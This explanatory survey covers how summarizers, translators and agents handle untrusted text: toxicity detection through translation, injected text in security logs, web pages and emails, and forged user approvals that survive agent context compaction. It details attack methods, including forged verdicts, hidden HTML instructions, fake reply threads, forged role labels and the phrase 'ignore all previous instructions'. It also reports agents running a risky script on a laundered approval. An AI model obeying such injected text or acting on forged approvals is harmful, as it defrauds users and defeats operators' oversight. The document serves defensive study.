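The case for translating first rests on how well the whole pipeline separates toxic posts from harmless ones. *Translate, then Detect* measures this with the area under the curve (AUC), the same quantity as the AUROC used for injection detectors. A classifier gives each post a score and flags those above some threshold *t*. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of toxic posts it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless posts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates from 0 to 1, which traces a curve, and the AUC is the area under it:

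$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(t)\, d\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

The AUC is also the share of pairs, each made up of one toxic and one harmless post, in which the toxic post scores higher. Suppose two toxic posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.1. The toxic post scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC doesn't depend on where an operator sets the threshold, which helps when comparing classifiers whose scores run on different scales.

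Meta's researchers collected ten sets of human-labeled posts and tested combinations of translators and openly available classifiers. The translators included GPT-4o, two smaller language models, and NLLB, a dedicated translation system. For each language, the researchers compared the best translation pipeline with the best classifier run on the original text. They grouped classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test posts separately, because a platform usually has no such classifier. The table shows eight of the 17 languages.

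| Language | Original text, classifier trained on matching data | Original text, other classifier | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | none | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | none | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | none | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | none | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Hindi | none | 0.46 | 0.44 |

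In Ukrainian, the gain is large enough to make a poor filter useful. In the seven languages that had a classifier with matching training data, translation beat that classifier in only three (Amharic, German and Turkish), tied with it in French and Italian, and came within 0.01 of it in Spanish. A platform with good labelled data in a language therefore has much less reason to translate.

Translation won in 13 of the 16 languages, but four of those wins came in languages where both approaches did worse than guessing. There were six such languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), all with scores below 0.5 for both approaches. In Telugu, for example, translation won by 0.49 to 0.43, but neither score is good enough for moderating a site. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset, so the low scores may be due to the data as much as the pipelines. Translation won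 in nine of the ten languages where at least one approach beat guessing, so the case for it looks stronger where detection works at all.

The comparison is also slightly biased towards translation, because the researchers picked the best combination for each language after seeing the scores, and translation offered more combinations to pick from. When they fixed the classifier and chose only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

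Translating first generally helped more when the translation was better and more text was available in the language. This is a drawback, because platforms most need help in languages with little data. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B judged translated text more accurately than the original in six of seven low-resource languages. A traditional English classifier given the translation also beat Llama given the original in six of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, and a stronger model might benefit less from translation.

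### When the translator refuses

When a translation model refuses to translate some toxic posts, the classifier can look better than the whole pipeline. Suppose 100 toxic posts arrive and the translator refuses 20. If the classifier catches 90% of the 80 translated posts, it catches 72 of the original 100, but a test of the classifier alone would still show 90%.

To find refusals, Meta's researchers passed each translation to Minos, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is a refusal. They counted only outputs with a probability above 0.95:

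$$R(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P_r(T(x_i)) > 0.95\right]$$

Here *T* is the translator, *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *N* posts, and *P<sub>r</sub>* is the estimated probability of refusal. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured this rate for Llama 3.1 8B before and after extra training on translation examples. The training lowered the rate in every language.

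People then checked a sample of the outputs that Minos had flagged. All of them were real refusals in Thai and German, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and only 40% in Levantine Arabic. The paper's prose describes the Ukrainian result as perfect, but its table gives 70%. A refusal rate based on Minos alone would be much too high for Levantine Arabic. The retrained model produced a valid translation for every post in the sample.

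The retrained translator refused less often, but the AUC rose in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text. The extra training presumably made some translations from low-resource languages less useful to the classifier. An operator therefore can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether such a change improves detection.

A refusal is some evidence that a post is toxic, since these models tend to refuse toxic posts. A pipeline that recognizes refusals can send the original post to another translator or to a person instead of scoring the refusal message. It shouldn't flag the post as toxic because of the refusal alone, since a model may also refuse to translate a post that quotes a slur to object to it.

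### When the translation is milder than the original

A translator can also obscure a toxic post without refusing to translate it. If a Spanish post threatens to break someone's legs and the English version says only that the person will regret it, the classifier gets a much weaker threat. The translation still reads well and contains no sign that the original was worse.

*Translate, then Detect* points out that slurs are particularly hard to translate because many have no direct equivalent. The translator has to choose between a milder word, a harsher one and an explanation. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* attributes changes in toxicity to biased training data and to hallucination, in which the model invents content. According to the survey, meaning is likely to change most in dialects and in posts that mix languages.

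Neither work measures how often translators soften a slur or a threat. The scores in *Translate, then Detect* cover the whole pipeline, so a missed slur could mean that the translator softened it or that the classifier failed to detect it. The good results in Ukrainian and Turkish suggest that enough toxicity survives translation from those languages for an English classifier to find it, but they don't show whether toxicity survives as well in the worst posts as in the rest.

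Language models in particular may soften toxic text when they translate it. The survey describes several datasets that teach models to rewrite toxic sentences as neutral ones while keeping the meaning. One has more than 10,000 English pairs, and another covers nine languages. Some researchers have also combined this rewriting with translation in a single step. The rewriting is useful in a writing assistant, but a model that has learned to do it could also do it in a moderation pipeline, where the operator needs the insult left in.

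Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that harmful acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret or demanding money, carry over between languages better than harmful words do. If so, a translation model would be less likely to lose a groomer's request for secrecy than a slur. They have not tested this hypothesis, and an English classifier that looks mainly for offensive words might miss the request even if the translation preserves it.

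### Reading the original language instead

Newer guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text, can read many languages directly. Qwen3Guard reportedly covers 119. Developers still use machine translation to produce much of the training data for these models from English examples.

Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models, a toxicity classifier and a word list in 11 languages. The systems had to tell implicit hate, which contains no slurs, from harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard both averaged an AUC of 0.81 in nine of the languages. Both scored only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54, barely better than guessing, in Hindi written in Latin letters. Native speakers did far better, with balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 0.86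 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implicit hate in romanized Hindi and 63% in Arabic, compared with 9% in English. PolyGuard missed less but flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in every language. These models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech is outside their intended task. Sabadin and colleagues are also affiliated with a company that builds its own safety systems.

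All five systems read the original text, so the results can't show whether translating first would have done better, but they do show how much the choice of test matters. A classifier from the TextDetox project scored 0.92 on Levantine Arabic posts in *Translate, then Detect*, beating every translation pipeline. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, a TextDetox classifier scored 0.56 in Arabic. Those tests were harder because they removed the words that often identify ordinary abuse.

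For embedded instructions, checking the original text looks more promising. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the inputs to several tasks, including translation, and tested detectors on those inputs before the model wrote anything. On the translation task, Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.915, and a prompted language model had 0.995. Two methods that read the attention inside the translating model, Qwen3-8B, scored 1.000. Operators can use those two methods only if they run the model themselves.

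Qin and colleagues then predicted whether the model would obey instructions in the input. Their system rejects an input only if the model is likely to follow an instruction in it, because other rejections would block useful work for no reason. On a sentiment task, for example, 265 of 500 attacks succeeded under one weakly worded prompt, while none succeeded under the two strongest. Strong prompts like these made nearly all rejections unnecessary.

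This works well for a model whose output goes straight to a person. But a translator resists an embedded instruction by translating it, so an instruction written in French reaches the next model in English. Sun and Miceli-Barone's models were most easily distracted in English, and it was the only language in which the LessWrong author got Google Translate to obey. The translation also gives an English injection detector its best chance of catching the instruction, if the operator runs one before the next model reads the text.

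## When a model summarizes emails, web pages or logs

A summary leaves out most of the original by design, so an omission is harder to notice than in a translation, where a missing paragraph suggests that something went wrong. An attacker who wants a warning or a payment date to disappear only needs to slightly change what the model leaves out, and the result still looks like a competent summary.

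A model that summarizes has much more freedom than one that assigns labels, because it chooses which facts to include and how certain to sound. If a log records an attempted break-in, the summary can mislead by leaving the attempt out, by calling it "unusual traffic", or by describing it correctly and adding that nobody needs to act. When a model only sorts log entries into "benign" and "malicious", an attacker can only try to change one label to the other, and an operator can measure how often that happens by testing the model on entries with known answers.

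### Attack text in security logs

Some companies use language models to read security logs for their analysts, even though attackers write parts of those logs. A web server records the address each visitor requests, the name the visitor's browser gives, and the usernames people try at login. One request can therefore contain both a break-in attempt and an instruction to the model that later reads the log. The attacker needs no account and doesn't have to lure anyone to a page, because the server logs every request.

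Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on artificial logs. For each test they generated 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and 80 were harmless, and added text to one attacker-controlled field in each of the 120. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled each entry, summarized it, or recommended a response. They tried four kinds of added text:

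- A direct override told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
- False authority claimed that the security team had already approved the entry.
- Forged structure imitated the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict.
- Disguised text put a prefix on the instruction to make it look like encoded data.

They tested each kind of text with no defence and with three simple defences. The basic defence put tags around every field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that replaced likely attack phrases before the model read them. The third kept the tags and warning but restricted the output to a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The table shows how often the two stronger kinds of text succeeded.

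| Defence | False authority, labelling | False authority, summary | Forged structure, labelling | Forged structure, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 17% | 96% |
| Tags and warning | 15% | 44% | 17% | 75% |
| Tags, warning and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Tags, warning and fixed outputs | 33% | 24% | 16% | 38% |

Pandey and Bhujang call summarizing the most vulnerable of the three tasks. That is true on average, but without a defence, false authority worked better on labels than on summaries. The high average for summaries comes from forged structure. GPT-4o-mini usually made its own judgement of the entry when picking a label, but when summarizing, it tended to treat the forged verdict as the log's conclusion and write a summary to match.

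The defences also worked differently on the two tasks. Tags and a warning cut the success rate of false authority from 68% to 15% on labels, but only from 49% to 44% on summaries, a change within the margin of error. Testing this defence only on a labelling model would therefore greatly overstate how well it protects summaries. Fixed outputs were less effective than the phrase filter against forged structure, perhaps because the forged verdict had already influenced the model by the time it chose a sentence. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the filter and fixed outputs together.

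Direct overrides, the best-known kind of prompt injection, never changed a label and succeeded on at most 15% of summaries. Disguised text had no effect on either task, so it serves as a control showing that GPT-4o-mini did report these break-ins in its summaries when the added text didn't sway it.

### What a check for false labels would miss

Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack on a summary as successful if the summary accepted the planted instruction, left out the break-in, or called the activity harmless when the log contradicted that. With forged structure and no defence, the attack succeeded on about 115 of the 120 summaries. These summaries omitted the break-in, softened it, or concluded that no action was necessary. By the paper's count, none carried an explicit "benign" label.

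A monitor that searched these summaries for false "benign" labels would therefore have caught none of the 115. Against false authority, it would have caught about one in seven, because 49% of summaries were misleading but only 7% had the label. With fixed outputs, 38% of the forged-structure attacks still succeeded, and the monitor would have missed them too because none produced a false label.

The figure of zero may depend on a narrow definition of a label. Pandey and Bhujang's example of a successful attack is a summary that describes an SQL injection attempt as routine traffic and adds that the entry "has been classified as benign". A monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have flagged it, but it would also flag accurate summaries of harmless entries, and an attacker could ask for a different word. If a summary omits the break-in, there is no word to search for, so a checker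 has to compare the summary with the log.

The exact rates probably won't carry over to current systems. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, the logs were artificial, and Pandey and Bhujang don't explain how they decided that a summary had softened an attack. Still, the difference between the tasks is large enough to take seriously. They suggest making the model cite the log fields that support any harmless verdict, so that an analyst could at least check the original log.

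### Instructions that people have already put on web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected attack texts that other people had published, whereas Pandey and Bhujang wrote their own. With a colleague, they searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

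The search produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials, documentation or news about prompt injection. After two reviewers sorted the matches, 15,387 embedded instructions remained, on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of these instructions, and about 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors.

Site operators wrote 78% of the instructions, often to keep AI companies from using their content. The most common purpose was to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them output random numbers (8,894 cases). Another 4,093 instructions were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or website, which is probably the most tempting goal for someone who wants to manipulate a summary. Thirteen were meant to extract secrets.

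To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues sampled 100 distinct ones, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every output to see whether the model had followed the instruction and whether it had explicitly pointed out the injection.

| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable summary |
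|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, including tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The paper attributes the higher rate for plain text to the missing markup. HTML can show a model that a sentence is in a comment or hidden by a style, but in plain text the sentence looks like the rest of the page. Extracting text from a PDF causes the same problem.

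Khodayari and colleagues caution that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because models failed on very long inputs. But excluding the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still far below the rate for plain text.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that some forms may not have contained the instruction. About half of the instructions in the full collection were in headers, which only the raw response includes. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 tested instructions were in headers. If many were, then when models did receive an instruction in plain text or HTML, they followed it more often than the table suggests.

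The type of model mattered too:

| Models | Followed the instruction | Flagged the injection | Failed to produce a usable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters (3 models) | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium (5 models) | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, at least 70 billion parameters (3 models) | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed, size not public: GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

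Small models followed 8.0% of the injected instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. Using software to strip a page to plain text and a small model to summarize it is a cheap and common design, but it combines the two riskiest choices. The medium and closed models flagged injections fairly often, and the small models rarely did, whatever the form of the page.

These rates are much lower than Pandey and Bhujang's 96%, largely because the attack texts were different. Around 99% of the collected instructions told the model to abandon its task, usually with some version of "ignore all previous instructions". Direct overrides like this also did poorly in the logs. The researchers could search only for wording they already knew, so the study doesn't show how well models resist a careful attacker who writes something new.

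A flagged injection is close to the "neutralized" outcome, since the reader learns of the instruction. But the rest of a summary that contains a warning may still be unreliable. In six runs, the model recognized the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German while warning about the page.

In about 70% of all runs, the models produced an apparently ordinary summary. In the rest, they followed the instruction 81 times, flagged it 838 times and failed 654 times. If the model received the instruction at all, most of the ordinary summaries had presumably dropped it, which protects a second agent but leaves a detector no evidence. Some may have reworded it, but the researchers didn't measure this.

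### An accurate summary can still cause harm

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, studied genuine web pages. Unlike the pages discussed so far, these contained no text planted to steer a model. In their experiments, the user makes a harmful request and tells an agent to base its answer on a particular page. Their "attack success rate" is the share of answers that at least partly comply with the request, meaning that GPT-4o scored them 3 or more on a five-point harm scale.

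They tested six open models on the request alone, with the full page, and with a 400-word summary of the page by GPT-4o. The summaries factually described the page's topic, claims and stance on the harmful behaviour, without adding safety advice. The average attack success rate was 22.2% without a page, 46.9% with the full page and 38.9% with the summary. Summarizing therefore removed about a third of the increase caused by the full page.

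Most of the improvement came from two models. Summaries lowered the rate from 58.3% to 38.7% for Qwen-2.5-14B and from 39.0% to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is slightly below Llama's rate without a page. Granite-3.1-8B hardly changed, and Phi-4-mini got slightly worse, from 12.0% to 13.4%. An operator can't assume a summary will help with any particular model.

The harm remains after summarization because it depends heavily on the page's subject. Across eight models, the average harm score was 1.80 without a page and 2.25 with pages that argued against the harmful behaviour. In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a page, but wrote a detailed one after reading emergency advice for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and reporting incidents. In such cases the harmful details often came from the model's own training, and the page seems to have activated them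 by bringing up the subject. When Nawal and colleagues masked the words specific to the subject, which a faithful summary has to keep, the models went back to refusing.

Fetching the page after receiving the request may also contribute to the harm. The average harm score was 2.66 when the agent received the harmful request first and 2.44 when it fetched the page first. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has taken a step towards fulfilling it. In the summary experiment, the agent also received the request first, so part of the remaining harm could come from the fetch rather than the summary. But fetching can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant pages fetched in the same way lowered the average score to 1.72.

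This kind of harm is difficult to detect in a page or summary because the text itself may be harmless. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 25.5% of the full pages as unsafe, and 18.8% of those that most strongly opposed the harmful behaviour. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs when the researchers gave it the request and the page together, but 35.0% when they replaced the harmful request with a neutral one to summarize the page.

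In a system where one model summarizes and another answers, a detector attached to the summarizing step may receive only the neutral instruction, while the user's harmful request goes to the answering model. The detector would then lack the information that helped it most in these tests.

### Gemini and the first reports of attacks on email summaries

An email security filter normally checks a message before delivery, and an assistant summarizes it afterwards. The attacker's lure may not exist until the assistant writes it. According to Immersive Labs (2025), the attacker now only has to get instructions past the email gateway, rather than a malicious payload.

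The prominent early case, in 2025, was Google's Gemini for Workspace. An attacker could use HTML formatting to hide text in an email from the recipient, but Gemini still read that text when it summarized the message. Rajora explains that the summary itself became the phishing message, so the visible email needed no suspicious link or attachment. SmarterMSP advised companies to train staff to verify any security warning through official channels, and to consider restricting AI summaries where information is highly sensitive.

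The accounts of the Gemini case are stronger evidence that the method is possible than that attackers have used it in a real campaign. Rajora writes that attackers had already adapted to Gemini, but doesn't distinguish a demonstration from observed attacks. Rajora also claims that the method bypasses email security controls. That is plausible for a filter that checks the original message for bad links and attachments, but a filter that looks for hidden text could detect it.

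The same summer, the email security company Barracuda reported in *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) that attackers were hiding malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails to AI assistants. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* described a fake Booking.com invoice sent in September 2025 with a large block of hidden text. The text told any language model reading the email to classify it as benign, so it targeted a scanner's label rather than a summary.

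Scanners remained the main target well into 2026. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026), of the email security company Sublime Security, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections they had seen in real attacks tried to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. A summary gives an attacker more freedom than a verdict does, but criminals had good reason to target the verdict, because an email that a scanner blocks never reaches the recipient's assistant.

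### Laboratory tests of email summaries

*AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, March 2026) describes tests of Microsoft Copilot by the security company Permiso. Permiso's researchers added text to emails and asked Copilot to summarize them. In some cases, Copilot displayed a believable security alert that they had planted. Copilot's behaviour varied between the interfaces they tried.

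Researchers ran these tests in business environments. In the successful cases, any checks on the emails or summaries failed to stop the false alert. One of the researchers told Underhill that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became when it appeared inside the assistant. A reader who would distrust a warning from an unknown sender may trust the same warning from Copilot.

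*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026), from the security company Forcepoint, described two emails that looked nearly identical to a person. One also contained hidden text that gave a different invoice amount and date, described the visible message as a superseded draft, and included an instruction not to mention it in the summary. The hidden text made up 472 of the 1,009 characters the model received.

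Gibney ran each email through a summarizer based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the attacker's date and amount (EUR 46,200, more than five times the real amount). They left out the genuine contact name and deadline, which appeared in all ten summaries of the clean email, and didn't mention the hidden notice or the conflict between the two versions. A detector reading these summaries would have found an ordinary invoice, as in the "obeyed" row of the supplier example.

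The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero, so the ten runs were close to repeating one run. The system also had no protection. Its prompt was a simple request to summarize, a script merged the email's headers and body into one piece of text, and no filter checked the original or the summary for injections. Gibney recommends passing only the visible text to the model and comparing the summary with the source email. That comparison would have caught the wrong amount here even without recognizing the attack.

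Gibney's team followed up with an attack that was harder to detect. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that forged messages in an email thread could alter the summary even without hidden text or commands to an AI. This too was a laboratory study, using six test emails with the forged material in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or in hidden text.

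A forged reply that gives a different amount contains no command for a detector to find. The forged thread resembles the forged verdicts in Pandey and Bhujang's logs, because both misinform the model about what has already been decided. To catch the forgery, a filter would have to check whether the earlier messages were real, for example by searching the mailbox, because the summary alone doesn't show this.

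### Phishing campaigns in October 2026

On October 7, Barracuda reported a real phishing campaign that used the same email to target the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open, with the password in the message. If the recipient had overlooked the email, hidden instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

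In this case, a filter did assess the original email, but the message came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filtering based on the sender's reputation. A reputation filter judges where an email comes from, so its failure doesn't show that a detector reading the full text would have missed the instructions. Mascellino mentions no check on the summary. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the report explains what the hidden text could do to a summary but includes no example of a summary it changed.

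Barracuda's real-world examples include an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarizer to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. The danger is almost the same as in the invented supplier email, except that this attacker wanted the change to appear as a task for an employee. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements before an AI system reads an email, checking the system's output, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to supplier records.

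*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes another invoice fraud campaign, which Sublime Security observed on October 22. The senders impersonated a cybersecurity company and demanded about $88,000, mostly from financial controllers. They also posed as the target company's own founders or chief executive and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The emails included fabricated reply chains, the same kind of material that altered summaries in Forcepoint's tests.

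Sublime found that the emails in the invoice campaign contained an instruction for AI agents that summarize or act on email, in tiny white text made of invisible characters. Such characters aren't proof of prompt injection, because Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used them only to split words like "funding" so that email filters would misread them. Sublime's finding concerns the original emails, and doesn't establish that any recipient's assistant obeyed the instruction or that anyone checked the resulting summaries. It does show that criminals had begun to write text aimed at AI summarizers as well as email scanners. The invisible formatting was also a clue that a written summary would not preserve.

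## When an agent summarizes its own history

In compaction, an agent replaces the record of its own work with a summary. This happens in the middle of a task, often without any person reading the summary. The agent usually continues without the original, so it can't check the summary the way a clerk can check the summary of an email by opening the email.

### How compaction works

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. During a long task, the window fills with the user's messages, the agent's replies and whatever its tools return, such as web pages and files. Once this history reaches a set size, the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, sends it to a model to summarize. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, lists a default trigger of 90% of the window. Inspect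 uses the agent's own model to write the summary unless the developer chooses another.

The harness then replaces the older messages in the context with the summary, and the agent continues. A log file may still hold the full history, but the agent works from the summary and treats it as its own notes. The summarizing model is therefore an upstream model and the continuing agent is a downstream model, even when the same model does both jobs.

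Suppose an accounts agent reads the supplier's email and later summarizes its session history. The summary might include the account number ending in 7730 without recording whether it came from the clerk or the email, so the agent could trust the number as if the clerk had supplied it. The summary might also omit the clerk's instruction to ask before changing any supplier record, and the agent could then change one without asking.

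### How outside text gains the user's authority

Harnesses normally store each message with a separate field for its role, such as user or tool. Before compaction, some flatten the history into one string and replace these fields with a plain-text label in front of each message. If a web page contains a line that begins with the user's label, the harness copies it unchanged, and the summarizing model can't distinguish it from a line the user typed. This false label is a different problem from the one Ye and colleagues found, which is that models mostly ignore correct role labels.

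In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how nine released coding agents summarize a history in which a tool result contains a forged line claiming that the user had already approved a command. Dabirsiaghi ran each agent's own summarization prompt and message format on three models, five times each, and a judge model decided whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's. The summaries did so in all 15 runs for pi, opencode and Aider, 14 for OpenHands and 13 for Cline. These five agents all flatten the history. The other four, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue, keep the role fields, and none of their summaries credited the approval to the user.

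The false approval's success depends mostly on the label. In a separate test on pi, it succeeded 87% of the time with a forged label and 6% of the time when the same words had no label. Codex's summaries often included the approval too, but as something a document contained, which is close to the neutralized outcome.

The summarizing model is meant to record what the user wants, and in this attack it records what looks like the user's wish, without obeying any instruction. The summary that reaches the detector plainly states that the user approved a command and contains no instruction to an AI. The tool result that would show where the approval came from is no longer in the context.

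### The live test on pi

Dabirsiaghi then ran the whole attack on the real pi program inside an isolated container. A scripted user asked why a software test was failing, and pi fetched a setup guide from a page the attacker controlled. The guide contained one forged line saying that the user had approved a setup script. Pi read the script, pointed out its risks and declined to run it. The user then triggered compaction and asked what came next. Pi ran the script in three of six attacked runs. In five comparison runs, which used the same guide without the forged line, pi asked for approval.

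In one attacked run, the summary kept pi's security concerns but added that the user had now approved the script. Pi ran the script two seconds after the user's next message, without checking it again.

The success rate of about 50% is rough. If the forged line made no difference, all three script runs would still fall among the attacked sessions by chance about 12% of the time. Dabirsiaghi did not count a sixth comparison session, in which pi ran the script before any compaction. The user's next message also mattered. After a bare "ok", pi never ran the script in three attempts, but after a slightly urgent message it ran the script even without the forged line. The paper is also inconsistent about the mechanism. It reports that the summary recorded the false approval in every successful attack, but also describes one success in which nothing in the summary was attributed to the user.

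In larger staged tests, the false approval reached pi's summary in every run, for histories of up to about 908,000 tokens, but the agent didn't always run the command. It did so in 5 of 5 runs with a history of 26,000 tokens and in only 2 of 5 with 263,000. The numbers were the same when the user had typed a real approval, so the agent wasn't recognizing the forgery. It was less likely to run a risky command when the approval was one line in a long summary.

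Pi's own earlier refusal was harder to overcome. Dabirsiaghi wrote histories in which the agent had inspected the script and given detailed reasons for refusing to run it. The false approval still reached the summary in 27 of 30 runs, but the agent ran the script in only one of them. In the live test, compaction sometimes erased the refusal or reversed its conclusion.

### Comparing the summary with what the user typed

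The simplest repair is to alter any role labels inside tool results before flattening the history, so that a forged label no longer looks real. A harness can also check the finished summary against the messages the user typed, which it still holds. In Dabirsiaghi's check, code compares each claim that the summary attributes to the user with those messages, and relabels any unsupported claim as unattributed instead of deleting it.

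Requiring an exact match demoted 72–100% of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. The better version tests whether a claim resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user typed. A low threshold catches more false claims but also demotes more legitimate ones.

| Threshold | False claims caught | Legitimate claims demoted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 9% |
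| 0.10 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.15 (recommended) | 77% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 56% | 0% |

Dabirsiaghi compares this with a rule in Gemini CLI's prompt that warns the summarizing model about injected instructions. On flattened histories, the rule stopped about 13% of the false approvals with a Claude model and 25% with a GPT model. Published classifiers caught at most 67%, and 42% when the attack text showed few signs of being an attack.

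The check beats the prompt rule by a wide margin on the same data. Its advantage over classifiers is less certain, because the classifier figures come from another study with different attacks. The 2% figure is also based on only four clean sessions. Nobody has tried to beat the check, and Dabirsiaghi expects that an attacker who imitated the user's wording would probably get past it.

### When the summary stands in for the user's request

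Role fields protect the history as it enters the summarizer, but the harness must then put the summary back into the conversation. Codex and Claude Code both insert it as a message from the user. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in the two products, and in the code of eight other harnesses.

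This placement undermines safeguards that rely on the user's latest message. One of them, Progent, has a model read the request and write a policy listing the tools the agent may use and the values it may give them. Progent blocks everything else. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request. A policy fixed at the start would not be open to this attack, but they avoided one because the agent then finished the second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

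In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker. When the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 with no defence.

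Stronger summarizers handled embedded instructions much better. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 kept the attacker's account number in 220 summaries and marked it as suspicious in 219 of them. The resulting policies rarely named the account.

An attacker can avoid these marks by writing a record instead of an instruction. In another experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice contained. The notice, written by the attacker, stated a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. The policy based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when GPT-4o wrote the policy, and in 189 of 320 (59%) when GPT-5.5 did. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed it.

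These percentages count permissions rather than actual payments. When Fei and colleagues ran an agent under 80 of the policies based on summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 cases. That rate is still high, given that the user had provided the correct account at the start.

Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary didn't always protect the agent, because a policy can leave the recipient open and the agent can reread the source. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the account, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer. In 80 runs under policies with such a gap, the agent carried out the attacker's action 26 times after rereading the poisoned item.

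### A limit on what text alone can show

Fei and colleagues proved that better summaries can't remove this problem. Their result covers any authorizer that reads text with nothing else to show who wrote which part. Take one record in that text, such as an account number in a notice. Let *P<sub>L</sub>* be the distribution of the whole text when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *P<sub>A</sub>* the distribution when an attacker did. If *p<sub>L</sub>* and *p<sub>A</sub>* are the probabilities that the authorizer allows a payment to that account, then:

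$$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The bound holds because the authorizer's decision depends only on the text, so its decisions can differ between the two cases only as much as the distributions of text do.

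For example, if the distance is 0.1, an authorizer that accepts 95% of genuine records will also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the authorizer accepts both equally often. Embedded instructions are easier to catch because there is no reason for an ordinary notice to contain orders to an AI.

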